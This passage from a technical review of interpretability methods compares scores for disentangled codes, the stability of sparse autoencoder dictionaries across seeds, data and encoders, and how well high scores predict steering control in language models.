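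One experiment used an encoder trained to store the factor z₁, which was correlated with z₂ and z₃. It compared a well-trained version with a poorly trained one and with one into which z₂ and z₃ had been deliberately mixed.

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for z₁ | R² for z₂ | R² for z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

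The well-trained code predicts z₂ and z₃ fairly well, as measured by R², but only because they are correlated with z₁. The deliberately mixed code contains both factors, yet its R² for them is lower. T-MEX ranks the encoders correctly. Its score of 0.12 for the well-trained encoder is about what chance would give, since each of the two tests that should be negative has a 5% chance of a false positive.

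T-MEX depends on sample size because it counts test results and ignores how strong each dependence is. The reported results use 4,096 examples per dataset. With far more, the tests would detect traces of a second factor too small to matter, and with far fewer, they would miss serious mixing. T-MEX also fails when one factor determines another. For example, if a circuit's resistance determines its temperature, the temperature cannot vary once the resistance is known, so the test finds no link between temperature and a code that stores it perfectly.

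Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, measure amounts of information instead. For a code c and a factor z they define

minimality = I(c; z) / H(c) and sufficiency = I(c; z) / H(z).

Minimality is the share of the code's information that concerns the factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the code holds. Minimality is calculated for each code using the factor that gives the highest score, and sufficiency is calculated for each factor using its highest-scoring code. In the example where size and shade agree nine times in ten, the perfect encoder scores 1 on both measures, whereas MIG gave it 0.47. A code that combines two independent two-valued factors into one number has a minimality of 0.5. Duplicating a code lowers neither score, so the measures are suitable if duplicates are considered harmless.

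Minimality also falls if a code responds to something outside the list of factors, such as the lighting, because that adds to H(c). In a test with such a nuisance, minimality was the only score compared that changed. Binning can again distort the score. If an evaluator sorts a continuous factor into 10 equal bins and a perfect code for it into 20, minimality is 3.32/4.32 = 0.77. Almudévar and Ortega found that the number of bins had little effect, but their factors took only five values.

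Almudévar and Ortega disagree with Joshi and colleagues about how correlation should affect a score. The packed code has a minimality of 0.50 if the two factors are independent and 0.68 if they agree nine times in ten, although the encoder is the same. Joshi and colleagues would call this a violation of their first requirement. Almudévar and Ortega think the score should rise, because when colour mostly follows from shape, a code for shape that also stores the colour contains little information unrelated to shape. They criticise DCI because its scores hardly changed with the dependence between factors in their tests.

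Both positions make sense for different uses. A higher score is fair when codes are read on data like the test data, because the extra colour will seldom mislead the reader. A score that ignores the correlation is better for someone who wants to edit the shape alone, or to use the encoder where the correlation no longer holds, because the full mixture of shape and colour then matters. It is also better for comparing encoders across datasets, since otherwise stronger correlation in a dataset raises its encoders' scores.

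Almudévar and Ortega also scored 36 trained encoders on each of three image sets and then introduced correlations into the evaluation data. They checked how well each score's ranking of the encoders matched the accuracy of a classifier given one code and 1,000 examples. Sufficiency stayed strongly related to this accuracy as the correlations grew, while most other scores did not. This is limited evidence, because sufficiency and accuracy from a single code measure almost the same thing. Minimality also tracked the older Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), which is a more independent check.

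IRS is still used for correlated factors. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to images whose factors all depend on the scene but do not cause one another, the situation IRS was designed for.

### What a careful evaluation would report

Most of these distortions are easy to detect if a paper gives the following information:

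1. The number of codes, factors and labelled examples, and the correlations among the factors in the test data.
2. The same scores after shuffling the labels, and for an untrained network with the same number of codes.
3. Results on examples that played no part in choosing codes or fitting probes. Mueller and colleagues choose the best feature for each concept on one dataset and compute MCC on another in which the concepts are uncorrelated, which guards against both chance matches and correlation.
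4. A score for each factor, and for each pair of factors that are correlated in the training data.
5. When the number of codes differs between methods, a control of the same size, such as random mixtures of the factors.
6. Several scores that test for different kinds of recovery. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports MCC with Pearson, Spearman and RDC correlations, along with R² and DCI. If the factors are independent, the differences between these scores suggest which equivalence class the codes belong to.

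## Whether discovered concepts recur across seeds, datasets and encoders

Researchers who train an SAE on a language model have no list of factors to score it against, so they often check whether a second training run finds the same directions. They call the agreement between the two dictionaries stability.

### Measuring agreement between dictionaries

Two runs can find the same directions in a different order, so an evaluator first has to pair them up. Scale every direction to length 1, and let dᵢ be the directions from one run and d′ⱼ those from the other. Stability is then

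S = max (1/n) Σ |dᵢ · d′_π(i)|,

where n is the number of directions and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so S is 1 if the dictionaries are the same up to order and sign. Fel and colleagues use this formula in *Archetypal SAE*. It works like the MCC score, with a second dictionary in place of the factors.

In the zebra example, the direction for stripes was (2, 0, 1) and the direction for grass was (0, 1, 1). Suppose a second run finds grass again but finds "zebra in a meadow", (2, 1, 2), instead of stripes. The best pairing matches grass with grass, at a cosine of 1, and stripes with the zebra in the meadow, at 0.89, so the stability is 0.95. It is this high only because directions have little room to differ in three dimensions. In the 768 dimensions of a small language model, the closest of 4,096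 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14.

Very different results can also have the same average. A stability of 0.5 could mean that half the directions recur exactly and the other half not at all, or that every direction has turned by 60 degrees. Many researchers therefore count the directions that have a close counterpart in the other run, usually one with a cosine of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

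A dictionary's random starting weights have nothing to do with the model under study, so if two runs start from unrelated dictionaries and reach the same direction, the match probably reflects something in the activations. Recurrence also saves work. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that if the directions change from run to run, people have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch.

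As with VAEs, though, runs can find the same concepts and all be wrong, because only the seed differs between them. They share the data, the sparsity rule and the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions. PCA is an extreme case, since it finds the same directions on every run even when those directions mix stripes with grass.

A real concept can also fail to recur. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 directions each. The learned directions matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but those from two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run used its spare directions differently.

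Still, stability and correctness tend to go together in artificial data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) compared several methods in 16 artificial settings. Agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the directions matched the true ones, and the equivalent correlation for the codes was 0.99. However, these data were sparse sums of fixed directions, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations are too.

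### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 directions, on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched directions between the runs twice, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They counted a direction as shared only if both methods gave the same match and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The runs shared 42% of their directions. For SAEs with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%.

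Adding runs reduced the share of unmatched directions only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched directions looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted with 86.5% accuracy when the direction was active. The direction it was paired with in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10 with it. A direction with a good description may therefore not recur, and a single run probably misses some directions that people would find useful.

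Song and colleagues found a higher stability, about 0.80, for TopK SAEs with 16,384 directions trained on a different part of Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% is lower partly because their test was stricter, and probably also because their dictionary was larger. They found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. Peng and colleagues found the same with a Gemini text-embedding model, where 91.8% of directions had a match under another seed in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768.

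The two groups disagree about which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs, which penalise the size of the codes, agreed better than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of them. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Three other comparisons include figures for both types. In one of them, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) counted the directions that recurred in at least 95% of other runs.

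| Source | Model | Measure | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | average cosine | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | directions that nearly always recur | 76–81% | 50–62% |
| Choi and colleagues | average of four models | average cosine | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Several things could explain the conflict. Song and colleagues tuned each type of SAE for the highest stability, and their ReLU version had many directions that were rarely active. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that Paulo and Belrose have suggested that different numbers of dead directions may be part of the reason. Nothing pushes dead directions towards the same place in both runs.

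Duplicate features raise the average match between runs, because if each run contains ten copies of a common direction, all ten pairs match. Choi and colleagues found many duplicates in ReLU SAEs, so some of the apparent stability of these SAEs may come from repetition.

ReLU SAEs also tend to reconstruct activations less accurately, but that doesn't seem to explain their greater stability. In the GPT-2 experiment, a ReLU SAE that explained 85.6% of the variance had 76% of its directions in the stable group, while a TopK SAE that explained 86.2% had 62%. On balance, the evidence suggests that ReLU SAEs are more stable, at least when few of their directions are dead.

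### What fails to recur

Rare concepts recur less reliably than common ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, directions that were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. A language model also rated the descriptions of paired directions as more similar when their cosine was higher, with an average of 8.3 out of 10 for pairs above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

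Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, with 16,384 directions each. About half of the directions recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. With longer training, the second share fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The directions that hardly ever recurred were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also responded more often to surface details of the text, and 39% of their descriptions contained the word "substring", against 11% for stable directions. Removing them from the reconstruction also damaged GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than removing stable directions did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity.

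Such directions are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional artificial data from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in the same plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but any given direction they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs found the plane in each run but represented it with different axes, as with the aligned and rotated circles.

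Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where the unstable directions from different runs occupied nearly the same part of the latent space. But this part had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the space's 768 dimensions. Regions that large would overlap substantially anyway, so the explanation is much better supported for the artificial data than for GPT-2.

### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

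Fel and colleagues found a stability of only 0.54 for a TopK SAE on DINOv2, a vision model. They tried to make SAEs more stable with the archetypal SAE, in which each direction must be a weighted average of actual activations, with no negative weights. This keeps the directions out of parts of the latent space that contain no data.

Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first summarised them as 32,000 cluster centres using k-means. The dictionary is

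D = WC + Λ,

where the rows of C are the cluster centres, each row of W holds the weights for one direction, and Λ is a correction whose size has a fixed limit. The correction lets directions move slightly outside the region that the centres span. On DINOv2, this version was almost as accurate as TopK and far more stable.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.71 | 84% |
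| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% |
| Archetypal SAE with correction | 0.93 | 89% |

Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability comes from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, W begins as the identity matrix and Λ begins at zero, so each direction starts as one of the cluster centres. Every run used the same centres, so the dictionaries, whose directions the stability score compares, were identical before training began. The runs differed in the order of their data and in their encoders' starting weights.

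Brzozowski and Chung distinguish between runs that agree at the end and runs that start apart and then converge. Only convergence suggests that the data determine the directions. To test for convergence, they trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 directions on Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between the two dictionaries. They measured this distance as one minus the cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the other run.

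With the shared start, the archetypal dictionaries stayed at a distance of about zero throughout. When Brzozowski and Chung drew the weights at random for each run, the distance started at about 0.88 and fell to 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Plain TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the restriction to weighted averages had slowed convergence.

They also used the same cluster centres as the starting directions for a plain TopK SAE. The table shows the distance after one-to-one matching, so lower values mean greater stability.

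| Method and start | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: distance | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.43 | 57% | 0.20 | 94% |
| Archetypal, cluster centres | 0.24 | 54% | 0.17 | 76% |
| TopK, cluster centres | 0.07 | 57% | 0.11 | 91% |

A shared initialization was enough to make TopK more stable than the archetypal SAE, and TopK also reconstructed the activations better. In this experiment, the archetypal dictionaries moved apart during training even though they started out identical.

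Their second objection is that the cosine can overstate how similar cluster centres are. Activations often have a large average, so the centres all lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. The average cosine between different centres was 0.36 for Pythia and 0.30 for DINOv2, and it fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation.

The size of this effect depends on how good the match is. If the average makes up a share f of each vector's squared length, and the remaining parts of two vectors have a cosine of c, the full cosine is

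f + (1 − f)c.

With f = 0.36, unrelated vectors score 0.36 instead of 0, but a match of 0.90 rises only to 0.94, so the inflation is largest for poor matches. It favours methods that keep their directions near the data's average, as archetypal SAEs do. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the data, which would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. It is unclear whether this affected the published figures.

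The criticism of the starting point is convincing, because a comparison cannot show that one method converges better if only that method starts from identical dictionaries. The evidence that the restriction slows convergence is weaker, because it comes from one layer of one small model and random weights may be a poor way to start an archetypal SAE. The image experiment used only pictures of rabbits, and Brzozowski and Chung did not try other settings.

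A shared start is useful to someone who wants to reuse the names of directions after retraining, but it gives little evidence about whether the directions are real. A fairer test would compute the cluster centres separately for each run, from different samples of the data. As of early December 2026, Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Choi and colleagues also tried to include archetypal SAEs in their comparison but could not get them to train reliably enough.

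### Solving for the codes

Choi and colleagues' method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), changes how an SAE computes its codes. An ordinary SAE estimates them in a single step, and errors in this estimate affect how training adjusts the dictionary's directions. In one artificial test, Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and found the best codes for each input by optimisation. This raised the codes' correlation with the true codes from 0.83 to 0.98 when the dictionary was good, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 when it was bad, so improving the codes after training does not make up for a bad dictionary.

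ConSDL therefore does this throughout training. For each activation x, it takes four steps:

1. Find non-negative codes z that minimise ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ, where x̂ is the reconstruction from the current dictionary.
2. Recompute the sizes of the active codes without the penalty λ, to undo its shrinkage.
3. Adjust the directions to reduce the reconstruction error.
4. In the same adjustment, push apart directions that are active together and point almost the same way.

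In the artificial settings, ConSDL recovered the true directions and codes almost perfectly, including with 12,288 directions. With that many, a TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine of only 0.18 with the true ones. Choi and colleagues then trained ConSDL on activations from two vision models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three seeds. The table gives the average cosine between paired directions. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

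| Model | Matryoshka | BatchTopK | TopK | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

ConSDL averaged 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for codes, which is 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six SAE methods in the study. Some of those methods were weak, and ConSDL's average gain over the strongest alternative on each measure was smaller, at 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for codes. MP-SAE, the strongest alternative on directions, scored 0.82 on that measure and 0.49 on codes, so its runs found similar directions but used them differently.

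MP-SAE also had many duplicates, which Choi and colleagues show can raise a stability score. Without the step that pushes similar directions apart, ConSDL scored 0.85 for directions on CLIP with its largest dictionary, but about 5,600 of its 12,288 directions were duplicates. After they removed near-copies, the score fell to 0.78, the same as the full method, which had almost no duplicates. A stability score is therefore more informative alongside the number of dead and duplicate directions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting all three.

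With the largest dictionary on Pythia, the method took about ten times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE, and about 22 times as long to compute codes afterwards. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters, and its scores on real activations remain well below those on artificial data.

### Different data

Small changes in the training data can also alter a dictionary. Fel and colleagues found that changing only 5% or 10% of the images reduced stability about as much as changing the seed.

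Larger changes are likely to matter more. An SAE trained without legal documents, for example, is unlikely to learn a direction for Supreme Court citations.

An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests how the mix of topics in a dataset affects the number of directions an SAE learns for each topic. They created ten groups of 80 artificial features, made some groups much more common than others, and trained an SAE with only 80 directions. The number of directions each group received was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.6 times as many. By this rule, the most common group would get about 38 directions and the rarest would get one or two.

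If real SAEs behave the same way, the choice of training text affects which concepts an SAE can find. An SAE might then lack a direction for a concept because the concept was rare in that text, even if the language model represents it clearly.

Some instability between seeds may also come from unsuitable training data. Seonglae Cho and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argued that ordinary training text partly falls outside what a language model has learned. When they trained SAEs on text the model generated itself, the SAEs were more consistent across seeds.

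The data used to explain a model can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues showed this in 2023 for probe datasets, the labelled images from which some methods draw their concepts. If one probe dataset has labels for grass and sky and another has labels for stripes and fur, a method limited to these labels might explain a zebra classifier by grass with the first and by stripes with the second. Both explanations could describe real correlations, but someone who saw only one could easily misunderstand what the classifier relies on.

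### Different encoders

Comparing dictionaries from two encoders is harder because their latent spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. A cosine between a direction in CLIP and one in DINOv2 has no meaning. An evaluator can instead give both encoders the same images and compare which images activate each direction.

Choi and colleagues used this kind of matching to check their CLIP results. They recorded each direction's average activation on 50,000 images and paired directions with similar records. This ranked the methods in the same order as cosines did. Both dictionaries in each comparison came from CLIP, but the procedure would also work for two different encoders. But the matches depend on the images. In the fruit collection, a direction for yellow in one encoder would match a direction for bananas in another.

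Other researchers look for shared concepts during training. FAR.AI's page *Thomas Fel* lists work on universal SAEs, which align concepts across several models. But a method designed to produce a common set of concepts gives only weak evidence that the models would have shared those concepts without it. As with archetypal SAEs, a test that starts from separately trained dictionaries would be more convincing.

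The same problem has affected comparisons between layers. One group matched SAE directions across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. Some of the matches may therefore reflect the common seed, although neighbouring layers probably share many concepts. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the directions with a match in the next layer also recurred across seeds, so a common seed is a poor explanation for those matches.

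To find out how much of this agreement comes from the encoder, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable directions disappeared, so they depend on something the trained model learned and not just on the SAE. Automatically generated descriptions did not reveal the difference, since they also predicted the activity of many directions from the random model well.

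The extraction method affects how well runs agree at least as much as the model does. In Choi and colleagues' results, changing the method on CLIP moved the average cosine between 0.37 and 0.78, while TopK varied only from 0.67 to 0.77 across the four models. Both vision models scored lower than both language models under every method in the table, which suggests that the encoder or its data also matters. The vision and language experiments used different training data, so the effect of the encoder cannot be separated from that of the data.

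The method also changes which concepts appear. On CLIP, a ReLU SAE had a single direction for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five similar directions for narrower features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. When Choi and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, ConSDL went from one direction for golden retrievers to six, including ones for fur, tails and puppies, but the ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same single direction. Both levels of detail can be stable across seeds, so agreement between runs is no reason to prefer either.

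## Whether high scores predict control and usefulness

Stability cannot show whether one direction for golden retrievers is better than six, so the choice depends on their intended use. Researchers usually give two reasons for wanting separated codes. The first is control, since changing a code that alone holds the size should change only the size. The second is that a later task that depends only on size should need few labelled examples, because the learner can ignore the other codes. High scores do not guarantee either benefit, because they compare codes with factors and leave out the model or task that uses the codes next.

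### Steering four concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested control in language models. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). It produced 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. They could set how strongly positive sentiment and the science domain were correlated in the training data by sampling some combinations more often.

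They passed the sentences through two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several types of SAE on the activations. They compared these with public SAEs trained on ordinary text and with linear probes trained on the labels. Each probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. Both models therefore have a separate direction for each concept, so the concepts can in principle be told apart.

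One type, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from pairs of sentences. It takes the difference between their activations, Δ, which cancels whatever the two sentences share, and looks for a linear encoder r and decoder q that minimise

‖Δ − q(r(Δ))‖², with the average of Σ|rⱼ(Δ)| at most β.

The limit β pushes the network to explain each difference by changing only a few codes. Locatello and colleagues used the same idea with image pairs, where separated codes need fewer changes than mixed ones. However, Mueller and colleagues paired sentences at random. With four independent, evenly distributed concepts, two random sentences differ in 2.4 of the four on average, so the changes were not very sparse.

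The probes scored much higher on MCC than every unsupervised method, and SSAEs came second. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation in the training data passed 0.5.

The DCI-ES scores were more encouraging. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for all the SAEs, and only completeness was low. Most codes followed one concept, but each concept was spread over many codes. Probes improved as they were given more codes, up to about ten, and probes on ReLU SAEs kept improving beyond that. These scores suggest that steering one code might have a weak effect on its concept but should leave other concepts unchanged.

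### Measuring the side effects

To steer a concept, Mueller and colleagues set its code to five times the largest value seen in training, decoded the result and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. They then used probes on the model's last layer to estimate how the probability of each concept value had changed.

Write Δ(i→j) for the absolute change in the log probability of value j when someone steers the feature for value i. The two measures are

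selectivity of i = Δ(i→i) / Σⱼ Δ(i→j)

independence of i = Δ(i→i) / Σⱼ Δ(j→i).

The sums leave out other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive also makes it less negative. Selectivity is low if the feature for i also affects other concepts, and independence is low if the features for other concepts also affect i.

Both are ratios with no upper limit. Suppose steering toward "positive" raises its probability from 1/3 to 0.9, which changes the log probability by 0.99. If the probability of past tense falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and that of present tense rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the absolute changes in their log probabilities add up to 0.41. If nothing else changes, selectivity is 0.99/0.41, or about 2.4.

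The table gives averages over concept values. The number after each type of SAE is the correlation between science and positive sentiment in its training data. Individual values could score much higher than the average, with the highest selectivity ranging from 0.61 to 2.74 across settings.

| Measure | Model | ReLU, 0.1 | ReLU, 0.9 | TopK, 0.1 | TopK, 0.9 | SSAE, 0.1 | SSAE, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
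| selectivity | Pythia | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| selectivity | Gemma | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| independence | Pythia | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| independence | Gemma | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The four concepts have eleven values in total, so each sum covers seven to nine side effects. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. One value with a selectivity of 2.74 raises the best average to 0.62. If that average weights all eleven values equally, the other ten average about 0.41.

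Correlated training data is not the main cause of the poor results, because the ReLU SAEs did equally badly at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Complete correlation did have a slight effect, though. Given the opening "Once upon a time" and steered towards science, Gemma wrote about a girl with a congenital heart condition. When the SAE had been trained on data where science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl was also brave.

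It is clearer that these side effects exist than how large they are. Steering at five times the largest training value takes the model far outside its normal range, where a probe that ignores tense in ordinary sentences may no longer ignore it. The ratios also penalise strong steering, because the log probability of a value that starts at 1/3 can rise by at most 1.1, while that of an unrelated value can fall without limit. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing SAEs than for predicting the effects of a gentler edit.

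### Additive does not mean separate

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the resulting change in a concept's log-odds with the sum of the changes from steering each feature alone. The sum closely predicted the combined change, with an R² of at least 0.98 in 22 of 24 comparisons and a lowest value of 0.93. They call this property disjointness and interpret it as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces.

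I doubt that it shows this.

If the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, the log-odds of a concept are a weighted sum w·h of the activation h. Adding two directions d₁ and d₂ then changes the log-odds by w·d₁ + w·d₂, whatever the angle between the directions. Even two copies of the same direction would pass a test of whether their effects add up. Passing is therefore evidence of linearity, but every feature could still move every concept. The result is still useful for combining edits, because the side effects also add up predictably.

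### Clean codes with side effects

High disentanglement and poor selectivity can coexist because reading a concept and writing it involve different directions. In the zebra example, the code for stripes never responds to grass, but writing stripes adds (2, 0, 1) to the activation. Grass also raises the third number, so if a later layer uses that number to measure grass, adding stripes makes it detect more grass. The side effect comes from that later layer, even though the code is perfectly modular.

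*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for what matters at the output. It measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the probability of the words that name it. For a small change δ in an activation, the expression of concept c changes by about

r_cᵀ F J δ,

where r_c marks those words, J gives the effect of the activation on the model's raw output scores (the logits), and F converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. A direction controls c only if it has a component along r_cᵀFJ, and is selective only if it has almost none along the corresponding vectors for other concepts. DCI uses neither F nor J, so it cannot test for this.

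Dictionary size may also explain part of the high scores. In Mueller and colleagues' TopK SAE for Pythia, 128 codes are active at a time and 97.6% are zero, which implies about 5,000 codes for four concepts. Joshi and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement rose to 0.80 with only ten codes per factor, even though every code was a mixture of factors. High informativeness is also unsurprising, because linear probes could already recover the concepts from the original activations, and a dictionary this large need not lose much of that information.

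In a large dictionary, completeness can be high even when a concept is spread over several codes. If ten of 5,000 codes shared all the importance for a concept equally, its completeness would still be 1 − log₅₀₀₀ 10 = 0.73. A much lower score means the importance is spread over many more than ten codes, even if a probe can do well with only ten.

Comparison with a random dictionary of the same size would show how much of each score comes from training. Mueller and colleagues included a randomly initialised SAE in their MCC comparison, but a random control is just as necessary for DCI disentanglement, because extra codes affect that score most.

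### RAVEL and the random dictionaries

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests control without using extreme values. It covers five types of entity, including cities, verbs and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language.

To test a feature for continent, an evaluator gives the model a prompt that asks which continent Paris is in, but replaces the feature's value with the one it takes in a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". The evaluator then makes the same replacement in a prompt about the language of Paris, where the answer should still be "French". Cause is the share of prompts in which the target attribute changes as it should, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is

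Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2.

Every replacement value is one that the model produces for some input, which makes a side effect harder to dismiss as an artefact. But an intervention can score about 0.5 without disentangling anything. A feature that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores 0.5. Replacing the whole activation gives a Cause near 1 and an Iso near 0, so it also scores about 0.5.

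Some attributes cannot be fully separated. If changing a country feature makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia, but the Iso score counts that second change as a failure. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible, and treat inseparable attributes as a finding about the model. In their comparison on Llama2-7B, the best method was trained with labels to change the target attribute while preserving the others.

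In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used RAVEL and three other tests to compare ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They fixed the dictionary's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's vectors in another, so that in the second, chance largely determined which inputs activated each code. In a "soft-frozen" version, directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 directions.

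| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| predicting concepts from a few codes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| editing attributes in RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These differences are very small for tests meant to show that an SAE has found a model's concepts. But the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Such an SAE can learn quite a lot, so its success is weaker evidence against the tests than a fully frozen dictionary's would be.

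The RAVEL result has a further explanation. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran the city–country test on three SAEs for the same model, Gemma-2-2B. They used a standard procedure that searches for the smallest set of codes to replace, and it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 codes, depending on the SAE. The model's activations have only 2,304 dimensions, so even 2,828 random directions would almost certainly span the whole space. With that many directions, the test result hardly depends on whether any single one represents a country.

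Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, at least when many features are rare.

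### Detecting a concept and producing it

In 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues reported that the feature that responds most reliably to a concept is often the wrong one for steering a model, because the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that produce it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore also chose features by their estimated effect on a probe at the last layer. Features chosen this way had much larger steering effects than those chosen by correlation, but slightly lower selectivity.

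Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, using 90 SAEs for three language models. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which passages activate it. To measure steering, they had another model rate the generated text from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text that contained the concept but ignored the instruction or wasn't fluent got a low score.

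The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active codes, and slightly negative among those with more than 500. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparser SAEs tend to be more interpretable and better for steering.

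They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This raised steering scores by 53% on average compared with the best earlier selection method. Interpretability no longer correlated with steering, but this comparison used the improvement from selection rather than the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well had less room to improve, so the result does not show that interpretability is irrelevant to steering among the best features.

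A feature that reliably detects a concept may be useful for suppressing it but not for inducing it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) detects concepts from the signs of a model's raw activations, without training an SAE. For a given concept, certain dimensions tend to be positive and others negative, and checking for this pattern identified concepts in running text with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. Reversing the signs made the concept's words less likely, but only when the reversal covered more than about 200 to 500 dimensions. Forcing the signs to match the pattern had no effect.

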